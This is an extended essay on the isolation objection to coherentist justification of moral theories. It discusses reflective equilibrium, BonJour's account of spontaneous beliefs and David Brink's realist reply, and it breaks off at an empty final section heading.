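# The Isolation Objection to Coherentist Justification of Moral Theories

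## Coherentism, moral realism and considered judgments

Coherentism is the view in epistemology that a belief is justified to the degree that it fits with, and draws support from, the believer's other beliefs. Only a minority of epistemologists accept it as a general account of justification, but it is popular in ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* traces this popularity to John Rawls, whose method for building moral theories many philosophers read as coherentist. The isolation objection to coherentism is that a person's moral beliefs might fit together perfectly and still fail to match the moral facts. This objection is most serious for moral realists, who think that moral facts exist and do not depend on what anyone believes about them. The philosopher David Brink defends moral realism and coherentism together.

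### The regress of reasons

Coherentism and its main rival, foundationalism, are both answers to a puzzle about where reasons stop. Suppose someone believes that tomorrow is Wednesday because she believes that today is Tuesday and that Wednesday comes after Tuesday. Those two beliefs can justify the first only if they are justified themselves, so we have to ask what justifies them, and then what justifies that. The chain of reasons either goes on for ever, circles back to a belief already in it, or stops somewhere.

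Moral reasons run into the same problem, usually sooner. Someone might say that cheating in the exam was wrong because it was unfair to the other candidates, but most people would struggle to give a further reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* presents this problem as an argument for scepticism. If every justified belief needs support from another justified belief, the chain of reasons must either go on forever or loop back on itself. A finite mind can't have an endless chain of reasons, and a circular argument gives no reason to believe anything, so nobody has any justified beliefs.

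Foundationalists reply that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs rest on them. Sayre-McCord, in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, points out that these foundations need not be certain or infallible, and that later evidence may override them. In ethics, most foundationalists have included some moral beliefs among the foundations, for a reason that goes back to David Hume. He noticed that premises about how things are never seem to yield a conclusion about how they ought to be. For example, the fact that a policy would make people happier implies nothing about whether to adopt it unless one adds that people ought to promote happiness. If Hume was right, any chain of moral reasons that ends must end in a moral belief. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought some moral beliefs could serve as foundations, such as the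 belief that one has a duty to keep promises unless a stronger duty overrides it. On his view, anyone who properly understands that claim is thereby justified in believing it. But people disagree about morality and have no obvious sense organ for wrongness, which raises doubts about any moral belief that a foundationalist treats as foundational.

Coherentists hold that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, not to a chain of them. They often compare the system to an arch, in which each brick supports its neighbours and is supported by them. Critics reply that mutual support is still circular. The comparison does not by itself answer this objection, but it shifts the burden to the critics, who must now explain what is wrong with mutual support without assuming that support must run one way.

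Sayre-McCord instead allows a chain of reasons to end at beliefs that are only permissively justified. He calls a belief permissively justified when the person's other beliefs give her, on balance, no reason to reject it, and positively justified when they give her reason to hold it. The beliefs that end the chain look like foundations, but their status depends on what else the person believes, and they lose it as soon as her other beliefs count against them. On this view, a belief she has no reason to hold can give her a reason to hold another, which would seem to let in hunches and superstitions. Sayre-McCord replies that people nearly always have reason to distrust their wild hunches, so most of these are not even permissively justified. He accepts that someone in another time or culture who really had no reason to doubt a superstition could justifiably rely on it.

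A coherentist can accept that people hold some beliefs without having inferred them. For example, someone might turn her head and find herself believing, without any reasoning, that there is a dog at her feet. For a coherentist, this belief is justified because she also believes that her eyesight has been reliable about dogs. She may also find herself suddenly sure, again without reasoning, that she will win the lottery, but her other beliefs count against that belief.

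### What coherence consists of

A coherent set of beliefs has to do more than avoid contradiction. The beliefs that Joan is sitting, that two and two make four and that tomorrow is Wednesday are perfectly consistent, and none of them lends the others any support. Sayre-McCord breaks coherence into evidential consistency, connectedness and comprehensiveness. A small set of moral beliefs shows how they work:

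- Marta wronged her brother when she lied to him about his share of an inheritance.
- It is wrong to lie to people about their own affairs.
- People can run their own lives only if they know the facts about their own affairs.

The set is evidentially consistent because, for each belief in it, the others do not on balance count as evidence against that belief. Evidential consistency is stricter than logical consistency. Someone might believe that every lie she has told to spare a friend's feelings did harm, but that the next one will do none. These beliefs are logically consistent, but the first is evidence against the second.

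The set is also connected. The principle about lying, together with the facts of the case, implies that Marta did wrong. The verdict on Marta gives the principle some support because the principle explains it. The belief about running one's own life helps explain why the principle should be true. The beliefs that torture is wrong, that courage is admirable and that promises bind are just as consistent with one another but much less connected.

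Comprehensiveness is how much the set covers. The believer could add views about fraud, medical consent and what parents owe their children, and the set would become more coherent as long as the new beliefs introduced no conflict.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, explain why defining support in terms of probability works badly in ethics. On a proposal that goes back to C. I. Lewis, a belief *p* coheres with a set of beliefs when P(*p* | the rest) > P(*p*), meaning that *p* is more probable given the others than on its own, and the others are likewise more probable given *p*. But philosophers widely take basic moral truths to be necessary, so if cruelty is wrong, it could not have failed to be wrong. A necessary truth has probability 1 whatever else one assumes, so no other belief can raise its probability. A coherentist can instead use a person's degree of confidence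 in *p*, which can rise and fall, or describe support as inference and explanation, as in Marta's case.

Hardly anyone has a fully coherent set of beliefs, so a theory would be useless if a single unnoticed conflict left a person with no justified beliefs. Sayre-McCord therefore ties justification to the most coherent subset of a person's beliefs. Beliefs in that subset are at least permissively justified, and have more positive justification the more the other members support them, while all other beliefs are unjustified.

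### Considered judgments

Coherentists about ethics usually say that people should make their moral beliefs cohere by the method that Rawls (1999) called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Rawls compared the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a bad one without being able to state the rules, and linguists look for rules that match those judgments. Similarly, a moral theorist looks, at least at first, for principles that match the moral judgments people already make.

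Rawls set aside moral judgments that a person makes hesitantly or with little confidence, when she is upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain one way or the other. The rest are her considered judgments, which she makes about a case or a principle with confidence and under conditions that favour good judgment. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, sums up these conditions as having the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of Oona, who believes that the American economic system is unjust. On reflection, she suspects that she may believe this only because she envies the very rich or doesn't really understand how the system works, so she sets the belief aside.

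Rawls's first list, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), was much stricter. There he also required that the case be a real rather than hypothetical conflict of interests, that the judge have looked carefully into the facts and given all concerned a fair hearing, and that competent judges tend to agree about similar cases. The judgment also had to be "intuitive", meaning that the person had not reached it by consciously applying ethical principles. He reasoned that nobody can honestly test a principle against judgments that the principle itself produced.

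The filters in *A Theory of Justice* include no such requirement, which matters for any attempt to treat considered judgments as a kind of observation. A considered judgment in the later sense may be spontaneous or may result from a long chain of reasoning. Knight therefore warns against using "intuition" and "considered judgment" interchangeably.

All these filters concern only the conditions under which a person judges, so someone calm, well-informed and disinterested can still be confident and badly wrong. The filter for confidence may even be harmful. Knight imagines someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Rawls's rule would have him discard the faint judgments and keep the firm ones, although principles might have supported the faint ones if he had kept them.

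### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when she has revised her considered judgments, her principles and her background theories until they fit together. Both judgments and principles are open to revision. For example, she might hold that it is wrong to lie to people about their own affairs, and then consider a case in which a doctor tells a frightened, dying patient that the illness will pass. If she judges, calmly and with confidence, that the doctor did nothing wrong, her judgment conflicts with her principle.

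In a narrow reflective equilibrium, she considers only the judgment and the principle. Narrow equilibrium allows only minor changes to initial judgments, so she will probably keep her verdict on the doctor and add an exception to the principle, so that lying to people about their own affairs is wrong unless the lie spares them distress. This only makes her opinions consistent. If her verdict was mistaken, she has now built the mistake into her principle.

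Daniels (1996), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, thought that a fit of this sort could not be enough, since the judgments may reflect only a person's class, culture or self-interest. In a wide reflective equilibrium she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant background theory. Suppose she comes to accept a psychological theory on which dying patients usually suspect the truth, and those whose doctors lie to them are lonelier and more frightened in their last weeks than those who are told. If so, the doctor's lie spared the patient no distress. The theory also suggests that her verdict went wrong because she pictured the patient's relief in the consulting room and did not think about the weeks afterwards. She withdraws the judgment and drops the exception, which she no longer needs. This restores the original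 principle, which is now supported by a theory about patients as well as by the case of Marta.

A background theory can support a moral principle only if it has support of its own. If someone believed the theory only because she already thought that doctors should not lie, it would add nothing to the case for the principle. Daniels therefore made it a condition of reflective equilibrium that the judgments supporting a background theory must be different from the ones supporting the principle.

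Rawls doubted that anyone could complete a wide equilibrium, since nobody can examine every possible principle and argument. He also left open whether there is only one. Oona's case suggests that there may be several. She thinks that hard work deserves a reward, but also that nobody is responsible for what they do. She can give up the idea of desert and arrive at a tidy, roughly utilitarian view, on which justice means producing the most well-being. Or she can put her ethics ahead of her metaphysics and arrive at a view close to Rawls's own, which protects what people are entitled to. She does the latter because she is more confident in her ethics. Someone with the same beliefs but more confidence in the metaphysics could have arrived at the utilitarian view.

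### Realism, and two theories of coherence

Whether it matters that Oona could have gone either way depends on what moral beliefs are about. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines moral realism as the view that people who make moral judgments are purporting to report moral facts, and that there are such facts, so some of the judgments are true. Many philosophers add that the facts are objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls the view without this addition "minimal" realism and the view with it "robust" realism. The isolation objection has its full force against robust realism. From here on, "moral realism" means the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes about them. A realist can allow that an act's wrongness depends on the pain it causes or the intention behind it, which are states of somebody's mind. She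 denies only that a person's or a society's belief that an act is wrong can make it wrong.

A moral realist has to distinguish coherentism about justification from the coherence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that the first is an account of what makes a belief justified and the second an account of what makes it true. On the coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true when it coheres with some specified set of propositions, usually ones that people believe. A suitably coherent set of moral beliefs would then have to match the moral facts, because its coherence would make the beliefs true. Some philosophers accept this view about morality and hold that torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong fits into a coherent set of moral beliefs. Realists cannot accept this, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä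 note two reasons why few find it attractive. The wrongness of torture seems to have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs about it, and on this view torture might turn out to be wrong for one person but not for another.

The American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that the coherence theories of justification and truth stand or fall together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, he reasoned that if truth were a matter of matching objective facts, coherence could not be the test of truth, since nothing guarantees that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches anything. Because he took coherence to be the test of truth, he concluded that truth must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that the argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. If the test is good but fallible, a false belief can pass it, and truth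 can still be a matter of matching the facts.

That reply lets a coherentist be a realist, but she must still explain how coherence is connected to truth, since even a fallible test must have some connection with what it tests for. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, and false beliefs can support and explain one another as well as true ones can. Sayre-McCord, a coherentist himself, grants that the mere coherence of a set of beliefs is no reason to think them true.

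Most earlier moral realists avoided the isolation objection because they were not coherentists. Brink (1989), in *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology*, lists Sidgwick, Moore, Ross and several others who combined realism with a foundationalist account of moral knowledge, apparently because they accepted arguments that realism requires foundationalism. Brink rejects those arguments, and a philosopher who does so needs to explain why revising her moral beliefs until they cohere should bring them closer to facts that don't depend on what she believes.

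## The objection that coherent moral beliefs could miss the moral facts

Philosophers first questioned whether coherence has anything to do with truth when discussing ordinary beliefs about the physical world. In 1952 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis granted that facts stand in a logical relation that might be called "coherence". But he held that no logical relation alone could establish that a judgment about the world is true, or even credible, because empirical knowledge also needs something from experience. In *Coherentism Discomposed*, Haack (1992) opens her critique of coherentism with this passage and calls the difficulty insuperable.

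Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, uses the example of a trial. If several witnesses tell the same story without having colluded, their agreement can be impressive. But if we had reason to think the trial was happening in a novel, their agreement would be weak evidence of a crime, because the novelist wrote the testimony to fit together. It would only be evidence of the novelist's skill. Someone who revises her moral beliefs until they cohere is a little like the novelist, since she has also made the parts fit.

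Laurence BonJour, for years the best-known defender of coherentism about empirical knowledge, stated the objection as forcefully as any critic. Coherence concerns only how the parts of a belief system relate to one another, so if coherence alone justifies beliefs, a system could be justified while "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe" (BonJour 1985, quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*). BonJour called this the input objection. It is now better known as the isolation objection, the name Moser (1986) used in *Epistemic coherentism and the isolation objection*.

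For moral beliefs, the objection runs as follows:

1. How coherent a set of moral beliefs is depends only on how the beliefs in it relate to one another.
2. Moral beliefs can relate to one another in all the ways that make a set coherent even if nothing connects them with the moral facts.
3. According to coherentism, a high enough degree of coherence is sufficient to justify the beliefs in a set.
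4. So, if coherentism is true, moral beliefs can be justified even if nothing connects them with the moral facts.
5. If nothing connects a set of beliefs with the facts, only luck could make them true, and beliefs that only luck could make true are not justified.
6. So coherentism is false.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since one could assess how consistent, connected and comprehensive a set of beliefs is without knowing whether any of them were true. Premise 2 leaves open what kind of connection is missing. It might be causal, like the one between a dog and someone's belief that there is a dog at her feet, but a realist who thinks that moral facts cause nothing could have another kind in mind. Most coherentists have tried to answer the objection by disputing Premise 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the influential coherentists give a special role to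 beliefs that are close to experience, which for BonJour were beliefs that arise spontaneously.

Premise 5 is the easiest to doubt. If someone had spent her whole life inside a perfect illusion, only luck could make her beliefs about her surroundings true. Many philosophers would still call those beliefs justified, because she has done as well as anyone could with what she has. A critic therefore does better to rely on the weaker premise that a person's moral beliefs are justified only if she has some reason to think they are at least roughly true, and that their coherence alone doesn't give her one. Sayre-McCord grants that coherence alone doesn't provide such a reason, so he has to deny that justification requires one.

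### Isolation, alternative systems and truth

BonJour's book distinguishes three objections that people often confuse. The isolation objection is that nothing connects a coherent set of beliefs with the facts. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent set could have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it, and coherentism would count them all as justified. The problem of truth is that nobody has shown why coherence should make beliefs more likely to be true. In *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (1978), BonJour had called the usual objections to coherence theories "familiar and seemingly decisive", although he had already published replies to the main ones.

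Constructing an alternative to a coherent moral system takes some work, because the alternative needs principles and explanations of its own. As Hauptli notes, one can't just negate every belief in a coherent set and expect the result to cohere. For example, the principle that it is wrong to lie to people about their own affairs implies that Marta wronged her brother. Its negation, that such lies are not always wrong, neither implies nor explains the claim that Marta did nothing wrong. Negating the beliefs therefore removes much of the support between them.

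Two belief systems can both be constrained by the facts and still tie, with neither better justified overall. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, give an example from quantum mechanics. Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory are very different attempts to solve the measurement problem, the puzzle of what happens when someone measures a quantum system. Each does better than the other by some standards and worse by others, and choosing between them has proved difficult. Neither theory is isolated, since both have to fit the results of experiments. Beisbart and Brun conclude that such ties can arise on any theory of justification, so they are not a special problem for coherentists.

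Moral beliefs could also be isolated from the moral facts if only one possible set of them were perfectly coherent. Suppose that every other set contained a contradiction or left something unexplained. Anyone who revised her beliefs for long enough would arrive at the coherent set, even if nothing had ever connected her with the moral facts. It is less clear that this isolation would matter. If the moral truths form a perfectly coherent set, it must be this one, and she would have found it by reasoning alone. But a realist can't assume that the moral truths are perfectly coherent. W. D. Ross thought that there are several basic duties and no deeper principle that unifies them. If he was right, a set of false beliefs unified by a single principle could be more coherent than the truth.

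A system of moral beliefs can have plenty of input and still miss the moral facts. A man whose parents taught him to despise a minority may often feel disgusted by harmless things its members do and judge, without any reasoning, that they are behaving badly. Some of these judgments may contradict principles he accepts. They come from outside his reasoning, but they reflect his upbringing. If they are no more likely than chance to be true, fitting the rest of his beliefs around them brings him no closer to the moral facts.

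The problem of truth is the most basic of the three. A coherentist who could show that coherence makes beliefs likely to be true would also have answered the other two objections, because incompatible sets of beliefs can't all be likely to be true, and a set that was likely to be true would have some connection with the facts. Alternative coherent sets make the problem of truth worse. If there are *k* equally coherent sets of beliefs, no two of which can be true together, and coherence is the only evidence anyone has, then no set has a probability of being true above 1/*k*. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, quotes BonJour's view that any adequate theory of justification must include some argument that people who follow its standards are likely to arrive at the truth.

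### Brandt, Hare, and Kelly and McGrath

In ethics, critics have mostly directed these objections at reflective equilibrium. The American philosopher Richard Brandt asked why anyone should trust considered judgments. As Cloos (2009) explains in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, the worry is that the method can produce justified beliefs only if the judgments that go into it have some initial credibility, meaning some likelihood of being true apart from how well they fit with other beliefs. A person's confidence in a judgment doesn't show that it has this credibility, since she may be confident only because her parents and teachers were. In that case, Brandt wrote in 1985, the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

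Defenders of the method have often replied that considered judgments are open to revision. Cloos thinks this misses the point, since Brandt was not accusing Rawls of treating them as infallible. A judgment can be open to revision and still have no credibility. Daniels agreed that a satisfactory account of why considered judgments are reliable would be good, but he did not provide one. He relied instead on wide reflective equilibrium, which helps only if some of the beliefs a person brings to it are credible.

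The British philosopher R. M. Hare complained that the method was rigged to fit our intuitions. Stainer (2018), in *Coherentism in Moral Epistemology*, presents this as a charge of circularity. Principles and background theories are supposed to help a person find her bad judgments. But she chose the principles because they fitted her judgments, and she may have accepted some of the background theories for the same reason, so she is indirectly checking her judgments against themselves. Daniels requires a background theory to rest on different judgments from the ones that support the principle, which rules out the most obvious circles. But both sets of judgments are hers, and the same upbringing may have distorted them all.

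Hare also took Rawls to mean that a fixed set of judgments decides which principles pass. Beisbart and Brun answer that every judgment is open to revision, and that critics underestimate how much a person may have to change. Their example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had argued in 1980 that some people's judgments about chance might be in equilibrium with a principle that licenses the fallacy, and that defenders of the method would have to call those people justified. Beisbart and Brun reply that probability theory, taken as a background theory, gives people a reason to abandon the fallacy, and that many people have corrected themselves. This is a good reply about gambling, but a gambler can also record what happens after each run of heads and find that tails comes up about half the time. It is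 hard to think of a similar record that would show a moral principle to be false.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath ask whether carrying out the method of reflective equilibrium flawlessly is enough to justify someone's beliefs. They imagine a person who has the considered judgment that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could hold this judgment while meeting all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. He then adjusts his other judgments and his principles until they all fit together. If reflective equilibrium is sufficient for justification, he is justified in believing that he ought occasionally to kill a stranger at random.

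A false conclusion is not enough to discredit a method. Jurors can be justified in convicting an innocent woman if someone has framed her well enough, and Beisbart and Brun rightly say that no theory of justification should have to turn arbitrary starting points into sensible results. But the jurors had good evidence, whereas the man who believes in random killing never had any reason to believe in it. Kelly and McGrath think the method can justify a person's conclusions only if it was reasonable for her to hold the judgments she started from. If so, much of the justification comes from whatever made those judgments reasonable before she began to look for coherence.

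Beisbart and Brun accept that some of the judgments in a reflective equilibrium must have credibility that does not come from coherence. They conclude that reflective equilibrium is a weak form of foundationalism rather than a coherentist method. This answers Brandt's demand in principle, but a coherentist can't accept it without giving up coherentism.

### Two codes for one valley

A coherentist might also say that the man who believes in random killing could never finish the process. If the rest of his moral beliefs are ordinary, he will struggle to find a principle that both requires random killing and forbids murder. Two moral codes that contain nothing so bizarre would be a better test of coherentism.

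Ines and Tomas live in a river valley. After heavy rain, the council can open a sluice, which saves the valley's crops but floods the homes of strangers downstream. Ines and Tomas agree on all the non-moral facts, including that the flood would cause more suffering downstream than it would prevent in the valley, and that people downstream feel pain as keenly as anyone else. But they disagree about whether outsiders' suffering counts.

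| Part of the code | Ines | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The council ought to keep the sluice shut. | The council ought to open the sluice. |
| Principle | People ought to prevent as much suffering as they can, whoever would suffer. | People ought to prevent as much suffering as they can within their own community. |
| Explanation of the principle | Suffering matters because of how it feels, and it feels the same to an outsider. | People owe help to those who share their burdens, and outsiders do not share them. |
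| Why some people feel otherwise | Affection for neighbours makes people overlook strangers. | Strangers resemble neighbours, so people feel a pity for them that only neighbours are owed. |

The two codes are equally connected. In each, the principle and the facts about the flood imply the verdict, another belief explains the principle, and the last belief explains why a reasonable person might be drawn to the opposite view. They can also be equally comprehensive. On questions about war, trade, famine relief or refugees, Ines asks how much suffering each option would cause, and Tomas asks how much of that suffering would fall on his own community.

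Ines might say that Tomas's code is inconsistent, because he admits that outsiders feel pain as keenly as his neighbours do. She takes this as strong evidence that outsiders' suffering counts just as much. But it is evidence only for someone who thinks suffering matters because of how it feels, and Tomas thinks it matters to other people because of what they share with the sufferer. He also makes no exception for himself, since he accepts that the people downstream would be right to flood his valley to save their own homes.

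She could point out that her principle is simpler, since it doesn't distinguish between members and outsiders. Tomas could answer that his code is simpler elsewhere. He can explain why parents should put their own children first in the same way that he explains everything else, while she has to either explain separately why this is permissible or deny that it is. But simplicity is a poor guide here, since a code on which nobody's suffering counts would be simpler than either of theirs.

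Background theories don't settle the matter either. Suppose both come to believe that humans evolved to care about their own group because groups whose members helped one another survived. Ines concludes that Tomas's feelings about outsiders are a relic of evolution and that he should ignore them. Tomas concludes that morality exists to hold communities together, which is roughly what he already thought. Each fits the same theory into the moral code they already had.

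Ines and Tomas could talk to each other. Beisbart and Brun report an argument from Catherine Elgin and others that someone who learns that another person has reached a different equilibrium has a reason to consider that person's judgments and perhaps to revise her own. This is sensible advice, and it might make both of them less sure of themselves, but it applies equally to both, so it gives neither code an advantage.

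Four beliefs don't make a complete morality, and the codes might not remain equally coherent as they grew. Tomas will have to decide whether a family that arrived last year belongs to the valley, and whether a daughter who marries downstream has left it. Ines will have to decide whether she may buy her son a bicycle while strangers go hungry. According to Beisbart and Brun, Folke Tersman has argued that at some level of coherence it becomes virtually impossible for one person to be justified in believing something while another is justified in denying it. If he is right, Ines and Tomas can't both extend their codes indefinitely without losing coherence. But a realist would still need a reason to think that the person with the false principle would be the one to lose it, because a false principle with convenient implications might be easier to extend than a true one with awkward implications.

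Each of them could add to the code a belief that his or her own calm judgments about strangers are reliable, so the addition would not favor either of them. BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, admits that his own coherentism failed in much the same way. Indefinitely many coherent systems could each contain the claim that the world supplies it with reliable beliefs, and a consistent coherentist can judge that claim only by its fit with the rest of the system.

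### Why the objection is a problem for realists

Not everyone needs to choose between the two codes. On a coherence theory of moral truth, Ines's beliefs could be true for her and Tomas's true for him. Constructivists, who think moral truths result from some suitable procedure of reasoning, may also be able to say that there are no moral facts beyond the procedure for either of them to miss. Cloos remarks that coherentists about ethics are usually constructivists, and that Brink is an exception.

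A moral realist has to say that at least one of them is wrong, because outsiders' suffering either matters morally or doesn't, whatever anyone in the valley believes. But comparing how coherent the codes are won't show which. If coherence is all that justifies moral beliefs, Ines and Tomas are equally justified, even though one of them may be badly wrong about whether to flood people's homes.

Realists about the physical world also think that facts don't depend on beliefs, but they can appeal to the senses. Someone with a perfectly coherent belief that the river is low can walk down to the bank and find that it is high. Foundationalists about ethics can't check moral beliefs by looking, but they can say that some of those beliefs have support that doesn't come from coherence. If Ines's principle is a foundation of the kind that Ross described, she has a justification that Tomas lacks, even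 if he can't see that he lacks it. This may not settle their argument, since Tomas will probably say the same about his own principle, but it allows a foundationalist to deny that the two are equally justified. Brink can't give this reply because he has rejected foundationalism.

A realist coherentist's best hope is that people sometimes form moral beliefs that don't come from their moral code. Suppose Tomas votes to open the sluice and goes to watch. As the water reaches the first house, he feels certain, without reasoning about it, that the council has done something wrong, though his principle implies otherwise. He now has to decide whether he has noticed something about the strangers' suffering or is only feeling the misplaced pity that his code led him to expect.

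## Brink's reply that considered judgments work as observations

Tomas has to decide what his feeling on the riverbank is evidence of. People face a similar decision whenever they see something that conflicts with what they believe. Someone who thinks the river is low and then sees that it is high will normally change her mind. A coherentist has to explain why she should, without treating what she sees as a foundation. BonJour gave an explanation in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), and the reply that philosophers associate with Brink extends it from eyesight to moral judgment.

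### BonJour's account of observation

BonJour called a belief "cognitively spontaneous" if a person neither infers nor chooses it, such as the belief that there is a dog at her feet. He held that such a belief still needs other beliefs to justify it. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli 2013) traces the idea to Wilfrid Sellars, who compared holding a belief to occupying a position in a game. Reasoning takes a player from one position to another. When a book on a desk causes someone to believe that there is a book there, she enters the game from outside, but only her other beliefs can justify that belief.

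BonJour's own example was a red book on his desk. He doesn't infer that the book is there, but if someone challenged him he could argue as follows:

1. He has a spontaneous belief, of a certain kind, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. Certain conditions hold.
3. Spontaneous beliefs of that kind are very likely to be true when those conditions hold.
4. So his belief is very likely to be true.
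5. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

The kind of belief here is visual beliefs about the colours of medium-sized objects, and the conditions would include good light and a short distance. The argument doesn't work for every spontaneous belief. Someone who feels sure that a passing car was a Lotus may have no reason to think she is reliable about makes of car. Someone in a hall of mirrors who believes she sees a fat man is in the wrong conditions.

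BonJour thought that a person could support all three premises from within her own system of beliefs. She supports the claim about reliability as she would any scientific law about how observers behave, and many of her other beliefs bear on what the conditions are. It is harder to show that the belief came to her spontaneously. BonJour let her presume that her grasp of her own beliefs is roughly correct, and he described two signs she could look for. One is that she holds no other beliefs from which she could plausibly have inferred this one. The other is that the belief contains details that nothing she believed beforehand implied. For example, a chemist may predict a milky-white precipitate in a test tube, but then see a particular shade of white settling in particular swirls.

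On this account, a spontaneous belief has no credibility until the believer has reason to think that beliefs of its kind are reliable. Hauptli reports that BonJour used this point against critics who called him a foundationalist. A weak foundationalist would say that such a belief has some initial credibility.

A person could therefore protect all her opinions from observation by deciding that none of her spontaneous beliefs were reliable. BonJour's observation requirement, which Alvin Plantinga quotes in *BonJourian Coherentism*, rules this out. Under the requirement, a system must contain laws that attribute a high degree of reliability to "a reasonable variety of cognitively spontaneous beliefs" before any belief in it can even be a candidate for empirical justification. BonJour also wanted observation to be able to confirm or refute, at least indirectly, every claim that a person can't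 establish by reasoning alone. A coherentist who accepts the requirement no longer thinks that coherence is sufficient for justification, so he can reject the third premise of the isolation objection.

Michael Williams objected that BonJour had only moved the foundations to a higher level, because the standards that a system of beliefs must meet don't themselves have to be justified by coherence. A more pressing problem for a realist is that the requirement concerns what a person believes about her spontaneous beliefs, and she could be wrong about them. BonJour wrote that a system that meets the requirement will receive "at least apparent input from the world", and Hauptli replies that apparent input isn't enough. If a drug produced all of someone's spontaneous beliefs, she could still meet the requirement by believing that they came from her surroundings.

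### Why coherence over time might indicate truth

BonJour tried to close this gap with an argument about the long run. Suppose someone walks around a city for years using the same map. If the map were badly wrong, she would keep finding streets it doesn't show. She could redraw it each time, but then it would keep changing. If she has hardly had to change it, the obvious explanation is that it is roughly right.

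A system of beliefs is in a similar position, according to BonJour. Spontaneous beliefs keep arriving, and any of them might contradict what the person already believes. If her system stays coherent for a long time without constant revision, that needs an explanation. He thought the best one was that situations in the world cause the spontaneous beliefs that depict them, and that the system as a whole roughly matches reality. As Hauptli sets out the argument, the more coherent and stable the system is, and the longer it has lasted, the more likely it is to correspond closely to reality.

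The argument works only if the other possible explanations are worse. One is that the world causes a person's spontaneous beliefs but systematically distorts them all. BonJour replied that the distorted picture would then need to have the same structure as the true one, which would be a massive coincidence. Another is that a demon feeds the person a consistent set of illusions, which BonJour considered extremely improbable before any evidence comes in. Plantinga points out that BonJour also called it "highly unlikely" that the person's beliefs match reality. BonJour claimed only that a match was likelier than the alternatives, so the argument depends on comparing several very small probabilities. He later gave up the theory.

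### The moral version

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constructivism in Political Philosophy*, Brink thinks it is a mistake to treat coherence as part of what moral truth consists in. He therefore can't connect coherence with truth as a constructivist might, and needs coherence to be evidence of a moral truth distinct from it.

With moral judgments in place of visual beliefs, BonJour's theory gives this reply to the isolation objection:

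1. Some considered judgments are spontaneous, so a person does not choose them or derive them from her moral theory.
2. These judgments can contradict her theory.
3. She has second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about her own beliefs, about the conditions in which moral judgments are reliable.
4. When a spontaneous judgment meets those conditions, she therefore has a reason to think it true, even if her theory implies that it is false.
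5. If her moral beliefs stay coherent and stable while she keeps making such judgments, the best explanation is that they are close to the moral facts.

Most of this argument comes from BonJour, who supplied the idea of a spontaneous belief, the demand for beliefs about reliability, and the argument about the long run. Brink adds moral realism, the use of considered judgments as evidence for it, and a naturalist account of moral facts. Silverstein (1994), reviewing Brink's *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, complained that Brink did not come close to describing a moral test that resembles observation, so it is safer to credit Brink with the general strategy than with each of the five steps.

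Only some considered judgments are spontaneous, as Knight notes, and Brink's definition doesn't require spontaneity. In *Common Sense and First Principles in Sidgwick's Methods*, he defines them as those of our moral judgments that are more informed, reflective and stable than others. Someone who reflects on a case for long enough may even replace her first reaction with whatever her theory implies. For Brink's reply to work, she must use reflection to check her spontaneous judgments without using it to produce them.

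The beliefs about reliability are the hardest part to supply. Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Justification without Intuitions*, argues that Rawls's filters already contain them. Rawls discards judgments that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain, and anyone who does this must believe that fear and self-interest distort judgment. Rettig concludes that a considered judgment depends on other beliefs from the start, so a coherentist can begin with it without treating it as a foundation. He also discusses Richard Feldman's objection to BonJour. Most people believe their eyesight is reliable, but Feldman thinks they would be justified in believing what they see even without that belief. Rettig answers that this assumes a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, which coherentists deny.

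But Rettig also points out that Rawls wanted reasonable principles and set aside the question of whether they were true. Brink can't set that question aside. Someone may notice that she usually withdraws the moral judgments she makes in anger and keeps the ones she makes when calm. This is a good reason to think her calm judgments are stable, but a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low is stable too. She could discover the scale's fault by weighing herself on another one, but she can check her calm moral judgments only against other moral judgments, her own or someone else's.

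BonJour's argument about the long run is also weaker in ethics. Some societies kept slaves for centuries, and many of their members must have looked at a slave market and felt, without reasoning, that nothing was wrong. BonJour could say that systematic distortion of the senses would be a massive coincidence, but the lasting fit between these people's reactions and their principles is easy to explain, because they learned both from the same upbringing.

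### How natural facts are supposed to supply the link

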